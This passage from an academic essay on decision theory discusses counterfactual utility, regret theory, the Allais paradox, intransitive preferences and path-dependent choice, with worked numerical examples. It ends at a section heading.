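Koch and colleagues were responding to an example in which a counterfactual utility function recommends a greater risk of death. In Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), *Russian roulette*, a player faces a six-chamber gun and can switch to a seven-chamber gun, each with one bullet. Switching lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7. But under this utility function, in the spirit of "first, do no harm", a death that switching causes counts twice as much as a life it saves. The table assumes that the results of the two guns are independent.

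| Six-chamber gun | Seven-chamber gun | Probability | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | 30/42 | 0 |
| dies | lives | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| lives | dies | 5/42 | −1 |
| dies | dies | 1/42 | 0 |

The expected value of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the player should keep the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil think this makes no sense. They blame utilities that depend on unrealized results, and say such utilities violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The player also breaks a rule that Allais himself accepted, that one should never choose a lottery over another that gives a higher chance of doing well.

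Their remedy is to work out each gun's survival probability first and apply the asymmetry afterwards. Switching is then worth 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, so the player switches. Koch and colleagues object that this remedy is not well defined. One can write the original utility function in two ways that agree when each result is simply life or death but disagree when probabilities replace the results. One version gives 1/84 and the other still gives −1/21. The remedy also violates the independence axiom over the larger set. The original rule also gives 1/84 if everyone who would survive the six-chamber gun would also survive the seven-chamber one, because switching then saves 1/42 of players and kills nobody. The strange recommendation not to switch therefore depends on the assumption that the guns are independent.

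Koch and colleagues also argue that the recommendation can be reasonable in another setting, where a judge can release an arrestee or impose cash bail. Suppose 1/7 of arrestees would commit a new crime before trial under bail, and 1/6 would if released. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a crime by 14% of arrestees and causes one by 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to do harm than to fail to prevent it could prefer release. However, this example does not show that anyone needs counterfactual utility, since a judge could reach the same decision by treating bail as slightly bad in itself.

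Koch and colleagues have a better answer to the charge of inconsistency. Gelman and Mikhaeil compare two lotteries over life and death, and the player's preference between them is perverse. Koch and colleagues compare prospects over descriptions like "switched and died, but would have lived", and the player's preferences over those prospects satisfy all four axioms. Both claims are true because they are about different sets of outcomes.

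The larger set may still leave something out. Gelman and Mikhaeil describe a snakebite for which the current antidote fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition. A new antidote fails in the 1/7 who have an unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as in Russian roulette, but switching antidotes would kill people with a particular trait who would otherwise have lived. Gelman and Mikhaeil find the asymmetry easier to defend in this case. Koch and colleagues' framework can treat the two cases as identical unless the background facts include the genetic conditions. Koch and colleagues would say that a person may have a different utility function in each setting, but then the difference comes from something outside the results.

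Mikhaeil has since accepted that the roulette example shows little about settings in which people actually hold such utilities. In *The Application Matters* (2026), he doubts that medicine is one of them. The phrase "first, do no harm" does not come from the Hippocratic Oath, and taken literally it would rule out most treatment. The closest Hippocratic instruction to physicians is "to help, or at least to do no harm", which he reads as a commitment to each patient and not as a formula for weighing results. In a 2026 blog post on Koch and colleagues' paper, Gelman wrote that he had never thought the decision-theoretic concept of regret made sense. Koch and colleagues reply to such doubts that it is not a statistician's job to choose people's utility functions.

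Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, warned that if policy-makers optimize counterfactual utilities, "in general, more people will die". The same is true of optimizing any goal other than survival, including comfort or lower costs. They also objected that the approach relies on an "unverifiable metaphysics", since nobody can observe the same patient's outcomes under both treatments. Koch and colleagues partly answer this second objection. An agent may care what the other options would have brought without caring which outcomes occur together. Its utility function is then a sum with one term for each option, and ordinary trials provide all the probabilities it needs. With only two options, however, such an agent always makes the same choices as some agent with an ordinary utility function.

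### Three treatments for tuberculosis

With three options, a concern for avoiding harm can produce circular preferences. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) constructs an example about patients with latent tuberculosis. The numbers in brackets rank the results from worst (1) to best (6).

| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
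| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

The rule is to switch to a new treatment if, compared with the current one, it is at least as likely to help the patient as to harm them. Trials cannot show how the same patient would have fared under two treatments, so Sawant and Stensrud calculate the lowest and highest possible share of patients who would do better under one than the other. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3. But no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6. A doctor who follows the rule will switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak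 ones, leaving most patients worse off than if they had received nothing.

The rule produces cyclic preferences because it counts how often one treatment beats another, not by how much, so a fall from 4 to 3 cancels a rise from 1 to 6. An ordinary utility function does not have this problem. If the ranks are the utilities, for example, each treatment has an expected utility of 3.5.

Koch and colleagues reply that "strong antibiotics, when the alternative was no treatment" is a different prospect from "strong antibiotics, when the alternative was weak ones". The three comparisons therefore involve six different prospects, so the preferences do not form a circle.

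Koch and colleagues also suggest evaluating all three treatments together. Suppose a treatment gets one point for each of the other two that it beats, and the results are independent. Giving no treatment then scores about 1.11 on average, strong antibiotics 1 and weak antibiotics 0.89. This is a proper ranking, but it puts strong antibiotics below no treatment only because weak antibiotics are in the calculation. Compared with no treatment alone, strong antibiotics would win with a probability of 7/12. Koch and colleagues accept that preferences over the treatments themselves can depend on the context in this way.

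So Sawant and Stensrud are right that the preferences among treatments form a cycle, and Koch and colleagues are right that the preferences among the fuller prospects do not. But a doctor can choose only a treatment, not what the alternatives to it were. Likewise, the job candidate and the dean exchange only contracts, not the alternatives to them. We therefore can't infer how an agent will fare when offered a series of swaps from the fact that its preferences over the larger set satisfy the axioms.

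### Counterfactual propositions

The philosophers Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson also let agents value what might have been, but they deny that such agents maximize expected utility. In *Counterfactual Desirability* (2015), they discuss the Allais choices and a case based on a 1967 example by the economist Peter Diamond. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal claims to it. Many people would prefer a fair lottery to simply giving it to either patient. As with Machina's mother and her coin, no expected utility maximizer can have this preference if the only outcomes are "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney".

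Bradley and Stefánsson start from the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which ranks propositions instead of lotteries. The desirability of a proposition A is the average desirability of the possible worlds where A is true, weighted by their probabilities given A:

Des(A) = Σ Des(w) · Prob(w | A).

In Jeffrey's theory, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The theory does not imply *separability*, Bradley and Stefánsson's general name for independence and the sure-thing principle. But it cannot accommodate Diamond's preference if the description of each result leaves out what might have happened instead.

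They therefore change what counts as a possibility. Instead of a single world, it is a list, which begins with the actual world and continues with the world that would have been actual under each of several suppositions. An agent can then believe or desire the proposition "the coin landed heads and Bob got the kidney, but Ann would have got it on tails". Suppose the lottery gives the kidney to Bob on heads and to Ann on tails. Its desirability is the sum of

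½ · Des(heads, Bob gets it, Ann would have got it on tails) and
½ · Des(tails, Ann gets it, Bob would have got it on heads).

If Diamond does not mind which patient gets the kidney, these two desirabilities are equal. He will prefer the lottery as long as he thinks it better for Bob to get the kidney when Ann could have won it than when she could not. Any numbers that rank the first above the second will do, such as 1 and 0.

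The Allais choices require a similar inequality. Winning nothing after taking a risk must be worse if the person could have chosen a certain prize. The coupling does not matter because the concern is about certainty.

Bradley and Stefánsson see it as an advantage that one device handles both cases. The philosopher John Broome proposed adding regret to the outcomes in the Allais case and fairness to those in Diamond's. They reply that labelling an outcome "fair" does not explain what about the lottery makes it fair, and that new labels could justify any choice unless some principle limits them. They also point out that Buchak's theory can justify the Allais choices as a response to risk but not Diamond's preference, because in her theory a lottery is never better than its best prize.

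Their own agent still has to satisfy some axioms. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that an agent maximizes desirability if its preferences over these propositions are complete, transitive and continuous and meet two further conditions. The first is that if two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other is true" is no better than the better of them and no worse than the worse. The second is that the agent's preferences are consistent with its judgments about which propositions are equally probable.

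### Whether results that exclude each other can affect each other's value

Samuelson once doubted that rational choice requires expected utility, but a letter from Savage changed his mind in 1950, as *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017) recounts. Savage wrote that if one action has consequences at least as good as another's in every event, and better in some possible event, "any sane preferer" would prefer the first. Samuelson made a similar argument about a coin toss in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952). Heads and tails exclude each other ("if one comes up, the other cannot"), so he saw no reason why the prizes on tails should affect a choice between two prizes on heads.

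This argument answers the natural objection to independence that goods can complement each other. Someone who prefers a ticket to Paris to a ticket to London might prefer London if they also had vouchers for London theatres. *The Early Debates*, an online history of the subject, explains why lotteries are different. One lottery might offer an 80% chance of the Paris ticket and a 20% chance of the vouchers, while another offers the London ticket instead of the Paris one at the same odds. Nobody can win both a ticket and the vouchers in either lottery, so the vouchers are no reason to switch to the second.

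Fairness and regret don't depend on prizes going well together. Ann's chance of getting the kidney is a fact about how Bob came to have it, and it is still a fact after he has it. To exclude it, Samuelson needs what Bradley and Stefánsson call *ethical actualism*, the view that only what actually happens matters. Savage's letter leaves the same question open, since whether one consequence is worse than another may depend on whether "Bob got the kidney, and Ann had a chance" differs from "Bob got the kidney, and Ann had none".

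Bradley and Stefánsson also show that ethical actualism and separability are different principles. Suppose Ann gets the kidney if a coin lands heads, and it does. Someone who still thinks it better if Bob would have got the kidney on tails rejects ethical actualism. But if they think it better by the same amount whoever gets the kidney on heads, their values for heads and tails add up, and separability holds.

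A person can also accept ethical actualism and violate separability. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize, and a person cares only about actually winning it. "I would win if I opened the left box" is good news, because the person can then open the left box. But it is not news to someone who already knows that the right box would be empty. So the value of learning one of these facts depends on whether the person already knows the other, even though nobody opens both boxes. Samuelson's argument therefore does not establish separability, even for someone who agrees that only what actually happens matters.

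### What expected utility requires of beliefs

In Bradley and Stefánsson's framework, an act is a list of conditionals: Y₁ would happen if S₁ were true, Y₂ would happen if S₂ were true, and so on, where exactly one of the conditions is true. They call a desirability function an expected utility if

Des(Y₁, …, Yₙ) = Σ Des(Yᵢ | Sᵢ) · Prob(Sᵢ)

for every way of dividing up the possibilities into conditions. Each condition then contributes to the value of the act separately.

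They assume that when a condition is true, what would happen under it is what does happen. Given this, they prove that a desirability function is an expected utility if and only if two requirements hold. The first, a strong form of ethical actualism, is that the desirability of what happens must not depend on what would have happened under a condition that is false. The second is that the facts must be *probabilistically* independent of what would have happened under such a condition.

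The second requirement is about beliefs, and sensible people violate it. Someone who opens the left box and finds it empty should be certain that they would have found the prize in the right one. If they thought the two boxes equally likely beforehand, independence would require them to remain only 50% confident. Game theorists also violate the requirement when they infer, as they sometimes do, that a player has made a certain move because any other move would have gone badly for that player.

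Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality does not require anyone to maximize expected utility. They see nothing irrational in caring about fairness or about a sure prize one has turned down.

The argument about beliefs is less damaging to Savage than it may seem. He would divide the possibilities into "the prize is in the left box" and "the prize is in the right box", which do not depend on what the person does, and his theory then handles the choice easily. The counterexample works because Bradley and Stefánsson's definition also covers a division according to which box the person opens. They anticipate this reply and answer that a theory limited to convenient divisions and complete descriptions still does not apply where the value of what happens depends on what might have happened. Those cases include the ones Allais and Diamond had in mind.

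Bradley and Stefánsson differ from Koch and colleagues mainly over what to call these agents. Both assign a utility to each full description of what happens and what would have happened, multiply it by the description's probability, and add up the results. Koch and colleagues call the total an expected utility because they count each full description as one outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson do not, because the value of the act is no longer a sum of separate contributions from heads and tails. Gustafsson could accept the mathematics of both and still think the Allais chooser irrational, since neither theorem settles whether a refused prize is worth caring about.

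## Regret theory and preferences that run in a circle

The utility function that Koch and colleagues took from David Bell belongs to regret theory, a 1982 account of choice in which a person compares each result of an option with what the other option would have given in the same circumstances. This can explain the Allais choices, but it also allows someone to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which violates transitivity. Most theorists of the time were less willing to give up transitivity than independence.

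### Why its authors thought regret was rational

In 1981 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden were colleagues at the University of Newcastle. As Sugden recalled in *The history of 'Regret Theory'* (2015), Loomes asked him at a tea break why economists treat transitivity as an axiom of rationality. Sugden replied that he didn't think there was any real justification. Savage himself had proposed a rule called minimax regret, under which a person chooses the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. This is a consistent way to reason, and it can lead to circular choices.

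Loomes later read about Kahneman and Tversky's experiments and sketched a theory that used regret to explain many of their results. He and Sugden published it in 1982. Bell and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn each published a very similar theory that year, and all three were developed independently.

Bell stayed closer to expected utility. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), he suggested that the theory may only appear to fail, because money alone doesn't fully describe what a person gets. Someone who learns that another option would have paid more may feel a loss, and be willing to give up some money to avoid that feeling. Bell thought that including regret might also make expected utility theory a more convincing guide to how people should choose.

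Loomes and Sugden used regret to question the axioms. Sugden later said that most people can recognize these feelings in themselves, and that they don't seem irrational. A person who takes them into account maximizes the expected value of what they will experience, which decision theorists ought to accept as a rational way to decide. If such a person violates transitivity, that is a reason to doubt that rationality requires it. The economist Peter Wakker, who spoke at the same event, disagreed and said he considered such behaviour irrational.

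This defence also answers part of Gustafsson's objection to caring about an option one can no longer have. People who expect to feel bad have an ordinary reason to avoid the feeling, even if it is pointless. But the defence covers only people who will find out what the other option would have paid. It gives no reason to play safe to Schwarz's dying chooser, whose heirs will never hear about the draw.

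### The rule for choosing between two options

Suppose a person must choose between options f and g, and that one of several states will occur. State i has probability pᵢ, and in it the options give the results fᵢ and gᵢ. Loomes and Sugden start with a "choiceless" utility function u, which measures how good a result would be for someone who simply received it. They then add a term R for the comparison with the other option. In state i, a person who chose f over g has a total utility of

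u(fᵢ) + R(u(fᵢ) − u(gᵢ)).

R is zero when the two results are equally good, positive when the chosen option did better, and negative when it did worse. Loomes and Sugden call the positive feeling rejoicing and the negative one regret. The person chooses the option with the higher expected total.

Liu (2021), in *Regret theory under fear of the unknown*, gives a compact version of the next step. Subtract the total for choosing g from the total for choosing f, and the comparison depends on a single function of the difference in utility:

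Q(x) = x + R(x) − R(−x).

The person finds f at least as good as g if and only if

Σ pᵢ · Q(u(fᵢ) − u(gᵢ)) ≥ 0.

Q is skew-symmetric, meaning that Q(−x) = −Q(x), so an advantage for f counts exactly as much as an equal advantage for g does on the other side. If the graph of Q is a straight line, the sum is proportional to the difference between the two expected utilities, and the person simply maximizes expected utility. For a regret-averse person, Q is convex for gains, so a difference of 2 counts for more than twice as much as a difference of 1.

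### The Allais choices depend on the tickets

To apply the rule to Yudkowsky's version of the Allais problems, we measure money in thousands of dollars, set utility equal to money, and let Q(x) be x² for gains and −x² for losses. A person with this utility function who felt no regret would choose option 1B, because it pays more on average than 1A.

In Problem 1, 1B beats 1A by 3 with probability 33/34 and loses to it by 24 with probability 1/34. Weighting the squared differences by their probabilities and multiplying by 34 gives 33 × 3² = 297 in favour of 1B and 24² = 576 in favour of 1A, so the person takes the sure $24,000.

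In Problem 2, suppose that separate draws settle the two lotteries.

| 2A pays | 2B pays | Probability | Squared difference × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24,000 | $27,000 | 11.22% | 1.0 for 2B |
| $24,000 | $0 | 22.78% | 131.2 for 2A |
| $0 | $27,000 | 21.78% | 158.8 for 2B |
| $0 | $0 | 44.22% | 0 |

The total is 159.8 for 2B and 131.2 for 2A, so the person chooses 2B and makes the Allais choices.

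Now suppose a single ticket settles both lotteries, as in Savage's table. On ticket 1, option 2A is better by 24, which contributes 0.01 × 576 = 5.76 in its favor. On tickets 2 to 34, option 2B is better by 3, which contributes 0.33 × 9 = 2.97 in its favor. On the other 66 tickets, both options pay nothing, and Q(0) = 0. Because 5.76 is greater than 2.97, the person chooses 2A, and the Allais pattern disappears. The two totals are those from Problem 1 divided by a hundred, because the states with equal results have dropped out.

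(The square keeps the arithmetic short, but it is not quite a legitimate choice of Q. Since R is increasing, Q(x) must be larger than x for every gain, and x² is smaller than x for gains below 1. A person who feels no rejoicing, and whose regret is the square of the shortfall, has Q(x) = x + x² instead. This person would make every choice that the squared version makes in this section.)

Regret in this sense explains the Allais choices only under some couplings. Hagen's assignment of the tickets, with 2B paying on tickets 35 to 67, also produces them, by 240.6 to 195.8. A regret-averse person never violates Savage's sure-thing principle in a choice between two options, because a state where both give the same result contributes nothing to the comparison, whatever that result is. This person would accept Savage's table as a reason to choose 2A when a single ticket settles both lotteries, but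 the table has no bearing on a choice between two separate lotteries. They violate independence, however, because they care about more than the probabilities.

The calculation also shows how averse to regret the person has to be. Write down the condition for choosing 1A and the condition for choosing 2B with separate draws, and add the two inequalities together. What remains is

Q(27) > Q(24) + Q(3).

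The person must mind missing $27,000 more than missing $24,000 and missing $3,000 put together, as in the example, where 729 is greater than 576 + 9. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, call this property super-additivity and prove that, for independent lotteries, regret can explain Allais's example only if Q is super-additive for some gains. They also work out when the pattern should disappear. With logarithmic utility and one particular Q, someone who starts with more than about $21,000 takes the riskier gamble in both problems, even when the sure prize is $1 million and the largest prize is $5 million.

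Certainty has no special value in regret theory. The sure $24,000 matters because it pays in every state, so anyone who chooses 1B and loses would have received the money by taking the sure option. Someone who would simply hate to have refused a sure prize chooses 2B however the tickets are assigned. One could distinguish this person from someone who fits regret theory by showing them both Savage's table and asking whether they still want 2B. The simple dislike of having refused a sure prize is also closer to Allais's own defence of his example.

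### Three options with the same chances

In regret theory, preferences depend on which tickets pay, and this already conflicts with transitivity. Call lottery 2B *early 2B* if it pays $27,000 on tickets 2 to 34, and *late 2B* if it pays on tickets 35 to 67. The person in the example prefers late 2B to 2A and 2A to early 2B, so by transitivity they should prefer late 2B to early 2B. But they are indifferent between the two, because each pays $27,000 more than the other on 33 tickets.

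A smaller example gives a circle with no indifference in it. The three states are equally likely.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| b | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| c | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

Option a is worse than b by 1 in two states and better by 2 in one. The squared differences add up to 1 + 1 = 2 in favor of b and 4 in favor of a, so the person prefers a to b. Option b differs from c in the same way, and c from a, so the person also prefers b to c and c to a.

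Savage's minimax regret rule gives the same circle. Someone who chooses a over b can miss out on at most $1,000, while someone who chooses b over a can miss out on $2,000, and the same goes for the other two pairs. Replacing the square with any other Q for which Q(2) is more than twice Q(1) also produces this circle. If Q(2) is less than twice Q(1), the circle reverses.

All three options offer a one-third chance each of $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000, so someone who cared only about their own money and its probabilities would have no reason to prefer any of them. The regret-averse person is willing to give up money to get the option they prefer. If b paid $100 more in every state, a would be worse by 1.1 thousand dollars in two states and better by 1.9 thousand in the third. The squared differences add up to 2.42 in favor of b and 3.61 in favor of a, so the person would still choose a, even though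 b would now give a higher chance of doing well.

This behaviour fails two of Allais's own requirements for rationality, since the person has no consistent ordering of the options and turns down a lottery with better chances. Regret theory therefore explains the Allais choices with preferences that Allais would have called irrational. Its defenders can reply that the person is not choosing between probability distributions. The distributions don't show that a person who takes b and ends up in state 3 knows that a would have paid $2,000 more. Koch and colleagues could add, as they did for the tuberculosis treatments, that "a, when the alternative was b" is a different prospect from "a, when the alternative was c". Whether a trader could exploit the circle is a separate question.

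The theory still requires a good deal of consistency. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, derived a form of it from a set of axioms. For choices between two options, these resemble Savage's axioms without transitivity, though he had to strengthen some of the others. Liu describes a later set of axioms that includes d-transitivity, a weaker condition than transitivity. Under this condition, if f gives at least as much as g in every state, and the person finds g at least as good as h, they must also find f at least as good as h. The rule with Q satisfies d-transitivity, because improving one option's results can only increase the sum in its favour.

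### Why transitive regret becomes expected utility

One might hope to keep the regret and remove the circles. The three-state example shows why this is difficult. Replace the dollar amounts with any three results x, y and z, in the same rotating order, and write ψ(x, y) for the value of getting x when the other option would have given y. In regret theory, this value is Q(u(x) − u(y)). The comparison of a with b then depends on the sum

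ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z) + ψ(z, x).

The comparison of b with c depends on the same three terms in a different order, and so does the comparison of c with a. If the sum is above zero, the preferences run in a circle, and if it is below zero, they run in the opposite circle. A person with transitive preferences must therefore have a sum of exactly zero for all x, y and z. Since ψ(z, x) = −ψ(x, z), this means that

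ψ(x, z) = ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z).

If we define v(x) as ψ(x, z) for some fixed result z, then ψ(x, y) = v(x) − v(y), so the person ranks options by the expected value of v. A regret-averse person does not meet the condition, because they mind one large shortfall more than two smaller ones that add up to it.

The culprit might seem to be the adding up. Perhaps a person could combine the regrets and rejoicings in some other way, for instance by giving extra weight to the worst one. Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, ruled this out. They require only that ψ be continuous, that ψ(x, x) be zero, and that ψ(x, y) rise with x and fall with y. For each pair of options, they list the values of ψ with their probabilities, which they call a regret lottery. A preference is *regret-based* if the person finds the first option at least as good as the second exactly when some continuous function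 V gives their regret lottery a value of at least zero. V need not be a sum. By their theorem, a complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic preference is regret-based if and only if it maximizes expected utility. (A preference is monotonic if the person always prefers an option that is at least as good in every state and better in some.)

The argument first generalizes the circle to any option whose results depend on n equally likely states. If a fixed rule rearranges the results among the states, applying it repeatedly eventually restores the original option. Each version has the same regret lottery when compared with the next, so V has the same value at every step. A strict preference at every step would run in a circle, so a transitive person must be indifferent between all the versions. Splitting states into smaller ones and taking limits extends this indifference to any two options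 with the same probabilities of the same results.

Once only the probabilities matter, the coupling cannot affect the person's preference. Suppose two prospects both contain a 66% chance of Z. Since the coupling makes no difference, we can assume that one draw settles both and that Z comes up in the same states. The regret in those states is zero whatever Z is, so replacing Z with something else in both prospects cannot change the preference. With the other axioms, this implies independence, and it follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that expected utility can represent the person's preferences.

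### A gap in the proof

Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, found a mistake in the published argument. The 2011 paper stated the step about equal probabilities as a separate proposition, which assumed only that the preference was transitive, continuous and regret-based, not that it was complete or monotonic. Chang and Liu constructed two preferences that meet the stated conditions but violate the conclusion.

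In the first, V is −1 for every regret lottery, so the agent does not find any option at least as good as any other, or even as good as itself. The preference is transitive only because it never holds between any options. In the second, V is minus the average size of the differences between the two options. V is zero only if the options never differ, so the agent finds each option exactly as good as itself and cannot compare it with any other. Since neither agent ranks any option above another, neither would prefer a dollar to nothing.

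These examples refute the proposition as printed and expose a gap in the proof of the main theorem, which uses the proposition as its first step. They do not refute the theorem itself, which assumes completeness and monotonicity. In *Errata*, Bikhchandani and Segal accepted that the proposition fails without completeness and restated it with all its assumptions. They also specified the kind of continuity they had meant, which treats two options with the same probabilities as indistinguishable. This assumption is so strong that the conclusion follows almost at once. In *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence* (2024), they therefore gave a proof that uses a weaker kind of continuity, under which two options are close only if they give nearly the same result in nearly every state.

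Completeness is in dispute, as Thornley's example of the egg and wedding album showed, but allowing gaps in an agent's preferences would not let a transitive agent keep the preferences in the three-state example. If a transitive, regret-based agent finds a at least as good as b, it must also find b at least as good as c and c at least as good as a, because all three comparisons give the same regret lottery. By transitivity, it then finds b at least as good as a. The agent may therefore be indifferent between a and b, or unable to compare them, but it can't prefer a.

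### Lotteries that never share a draw

The theorem allows any statistical dependence between the options. An agent that only chooses between independent lotteries never faces the three-state example, in which a, b and c all depend on the same draw. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that, with independent lotteries, the sum rule is transitive for one family of regret functions, in which the value of a comparison grows exponentially with the difference in utility.

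For these functions, each lottery has its own score. Suppose a result's weight doubles with every additional $3,000. Winning nothing then has a weight of 1, $24,000 a weight of 2⁸ = 256, and $27,000 a weight of 2⁹ = 512. The score of a lottery is its average weight divided by the average of one over the weight.

| | Average weight | Average of 1/weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 256 | 0.0039 | 65,536 |
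| 1B | 497.0 | 0.0313 | 15,874 |
| 2A | 87.7 | 0.6613 | 132.6 |
| 2B | 169.6 | 0.6706 | 252.9 |

This person makes the Allais choices, and their preferences cannot run in a circle, because they always choose the lottery with the higher score. But their preferences are transitive only as long as the lotteries are independent. If a single ticket determines the outcomes of both 2A and 2B, as in Savage's table, the same regret function favours 2A by about 2.56 to 0.50.

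Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, question whether people compare independent lotteries result by result. Their example is a gambler who bets on black at roulette, loses, and wishes he had played craps. It would be odd for him to compare his loss with each possible roll of the dice in a game he did not play and probably did not watch. More likely, he regrets passing up the game of craps as a whole.

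They prove that if preferences based on this kind of regret are transitive, the gambler might as well compare his result with the rejected lottery's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount he finds exactly as good as the lottery. Someone who loses with 1B then compares getting nothing with getting $24,000. Someone who loses with 2B compares getting nothing with the much smaller amount that 2A was worth to them. This is fairly close to the simpler idea about refusing a sure prize, and it doesn't require the person to maximize expected utility. It is enough, for example, that a mixture of two lotteries always ranks between them. This condition is weaker than independence, and the scores in the table satisfy it.

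*Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2021) presents a later model that distinguishes circular preferences among similar options from circular preferences among very different ones. Under this model, a person could have circular preferences in a laboratory but transitive ones about insurance or investments.

### More than two options

The rule with Q applies to a choice between two options. With three options, each result has to be compared with those of two rejected options, and the rule does not specify how to combine the comparisons. Sugden extended his axioms to any number of options by letting the preference between two of them depend on which others are available. With this menu dependence, regret theory does not give a single ranking of the options.

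One simple extension, used here only as an illustration, compares an option with each of its rivals and adds up the scores. If a, b and c are all available, each beats one rival by 2 and loses to the other by 2, so they tie at zero. The circle appears only when the person chooses from two at a time. Now add $100 to every result of b again. With all three available, b scores 1.60, c −0.79 and a −0.81, so the person takes b. If c is withdrawn, they take a, although a and b are unchanged.

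The simpler concern about refusing a sure prize avoids the dependence on tickets, but it can also produce preferences that run in a circle. The utilities invented earlier were 1 for $27,000, 0.96 for $24,000, 0 for winning nothing and −0.4 for winning nothing after refusing a sure prize. Suppose we add an option D that gives a 99.5% chance of $25,000, and that $25,000 has a utility of 0.974.

| Choice | Expected utilities | Chosen |
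|---|---|---|
| 1A or 1B | 0.960 and 0.959 | 1A |
| 1B or D | 0.971 and 0.969 | 1B |
| D or 1A | 0.967 and 0.960 | D |

The person prefers 1A to 1B, 1B to D, and D to 1A. These preferences form a circle because 1B and D are each worth less when the sure $24,000 is available, and 1B loses more value because it is more likely to pay nothing. When all three options are available, D ranks first with a value of 0.967. Removing 1A then makes the person switch from D to 1B, even though they were not going to choose 1A.

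## Choice that depends on the path taken

Someone who makes the Allais choices can keep a single, transitive ranking of lotteries by giving up tree separability, so that a choice within a decision tree may depend on parts of the tree that can no longer be reached. Hammond's theorem and the money pumps both assume separability, so neither applies to this person. But the person must explain how a danger that has passed can still be a reason to choose one thing over another.

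### Risks already run

Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) gives the best-known explanation of why choice can depend on the path taken. Machina objected that coherence arguments assume, for choices over time, the same separability that people with Allais preferences reject in a single choice. Gul and Lantto's *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (1990) quotes his view that, for such people, a risk they ran but that did not come about is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not "gone in the sense of irrelevant".

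Machina's agent uses a single ranking of complete lotteries throughout the decision tree. At each choice, it combines each available option with the branches that did not occur, keeping their original probabilities. It then chooses the option whose combined lottery ranks highest.

In Yudkowsky's game, this agent reaches 12:05 after surviving a 66% risk of getting nothing. It still counts that risk, so it treats the choice between the two settings as a choice between 2A and 2B. The agent prefers 2B, so it leaves the switch at B and does not pay to move it back. If the switch started at A, the agent has spent one penny to get the prospect it prefers. It would not pay for the lock either, since it does not plan to move the switch later. Gustafsson's larger pump also fails, because refusing every trade is one of the available plans and is better than paying a cent for the same package. An agent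 that picks the best plan and carries it out therefore never pays.

However, the agent can't decide what to do at 12:05 from the options in front of it alone. Suppose a first roll above 34 had paid $24,000 instead of nothing. The options at 12:05 would be the same, but choosing A would now make the whole lottery a certain $24,000, while choosing B would make it a gamble with one chance in a hundred of nothing. An agent that values certainty as Allais described would take A. The agent also has to decide where the decision tree begins. People survive small risks every day, and the rule alone does not determine which of those risks belong in the lottery.

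Machina's example of the mother with one treat shows why someone might want such a rule. She tosses a coin, and Abbie wins. Ben then argues that his mother should toss again, because a minute ago she preferred tossing a coin to simply giving Abbie the treat. He would be right if only what lies ahead counted, and whichever child lost the next toss could make the same argument. The mother refuses and gives Abbie the treat.

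Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain the mother's refusal to toss again by suggesting that a half chance of getting something can be worth more than half as much as getting it. Suppose, for illustration, that a chance *p* of the treat is worth √*p* to each child. Giving the treat to either child outright then has a total value of 1, and a fair toss has a value of about 1.41. If the mother tosses again whenever Abbie wins the first toss, Ben has a 3/4 chance overall and Abbie 1/4, for a total of about 1.37. So once the coin has picked Abbie, giving her the treat carries out the lottery with the highest total value.

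Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a case in which a coin toss decides which of two people receives a good. The winner bears a small burden, but a third person could have had the good without one, so after the toss, giving it to the third person would do slightly more good. They argue that the toss benefited both entrants, including the loser, by giving them a chance, and that ignoring the result would take this benefit away.

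Bradley and Stefánsson do not think the same reasoning helps the Allais chooser. If this person wants to avoid risk or regret, taking the sure $24,000 at 12:05 avoids both, whatever might have happened on the first roll. The person should therefore take A and plan to do so from the start. Here they keep separability and give up the reduction of compound lotteries. To this person, a 34% chance of getting to choose a sure $24,000 is not equivalent to 2A chosen in advance. They think the person should even prefer to choose after the uncertainty has resolved, and so would turn down the lock.

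The better account depends on why someone makes the Allais choices. Allais thought the value of a winning ticket could depend on what the other tickets pay. This supports Machina, because the losing numbers on the first roll are among those other tickets. A person who just wants certainty or to avoid regret has no such reason to stay with B.

### Keeping to a plan against one's present preference

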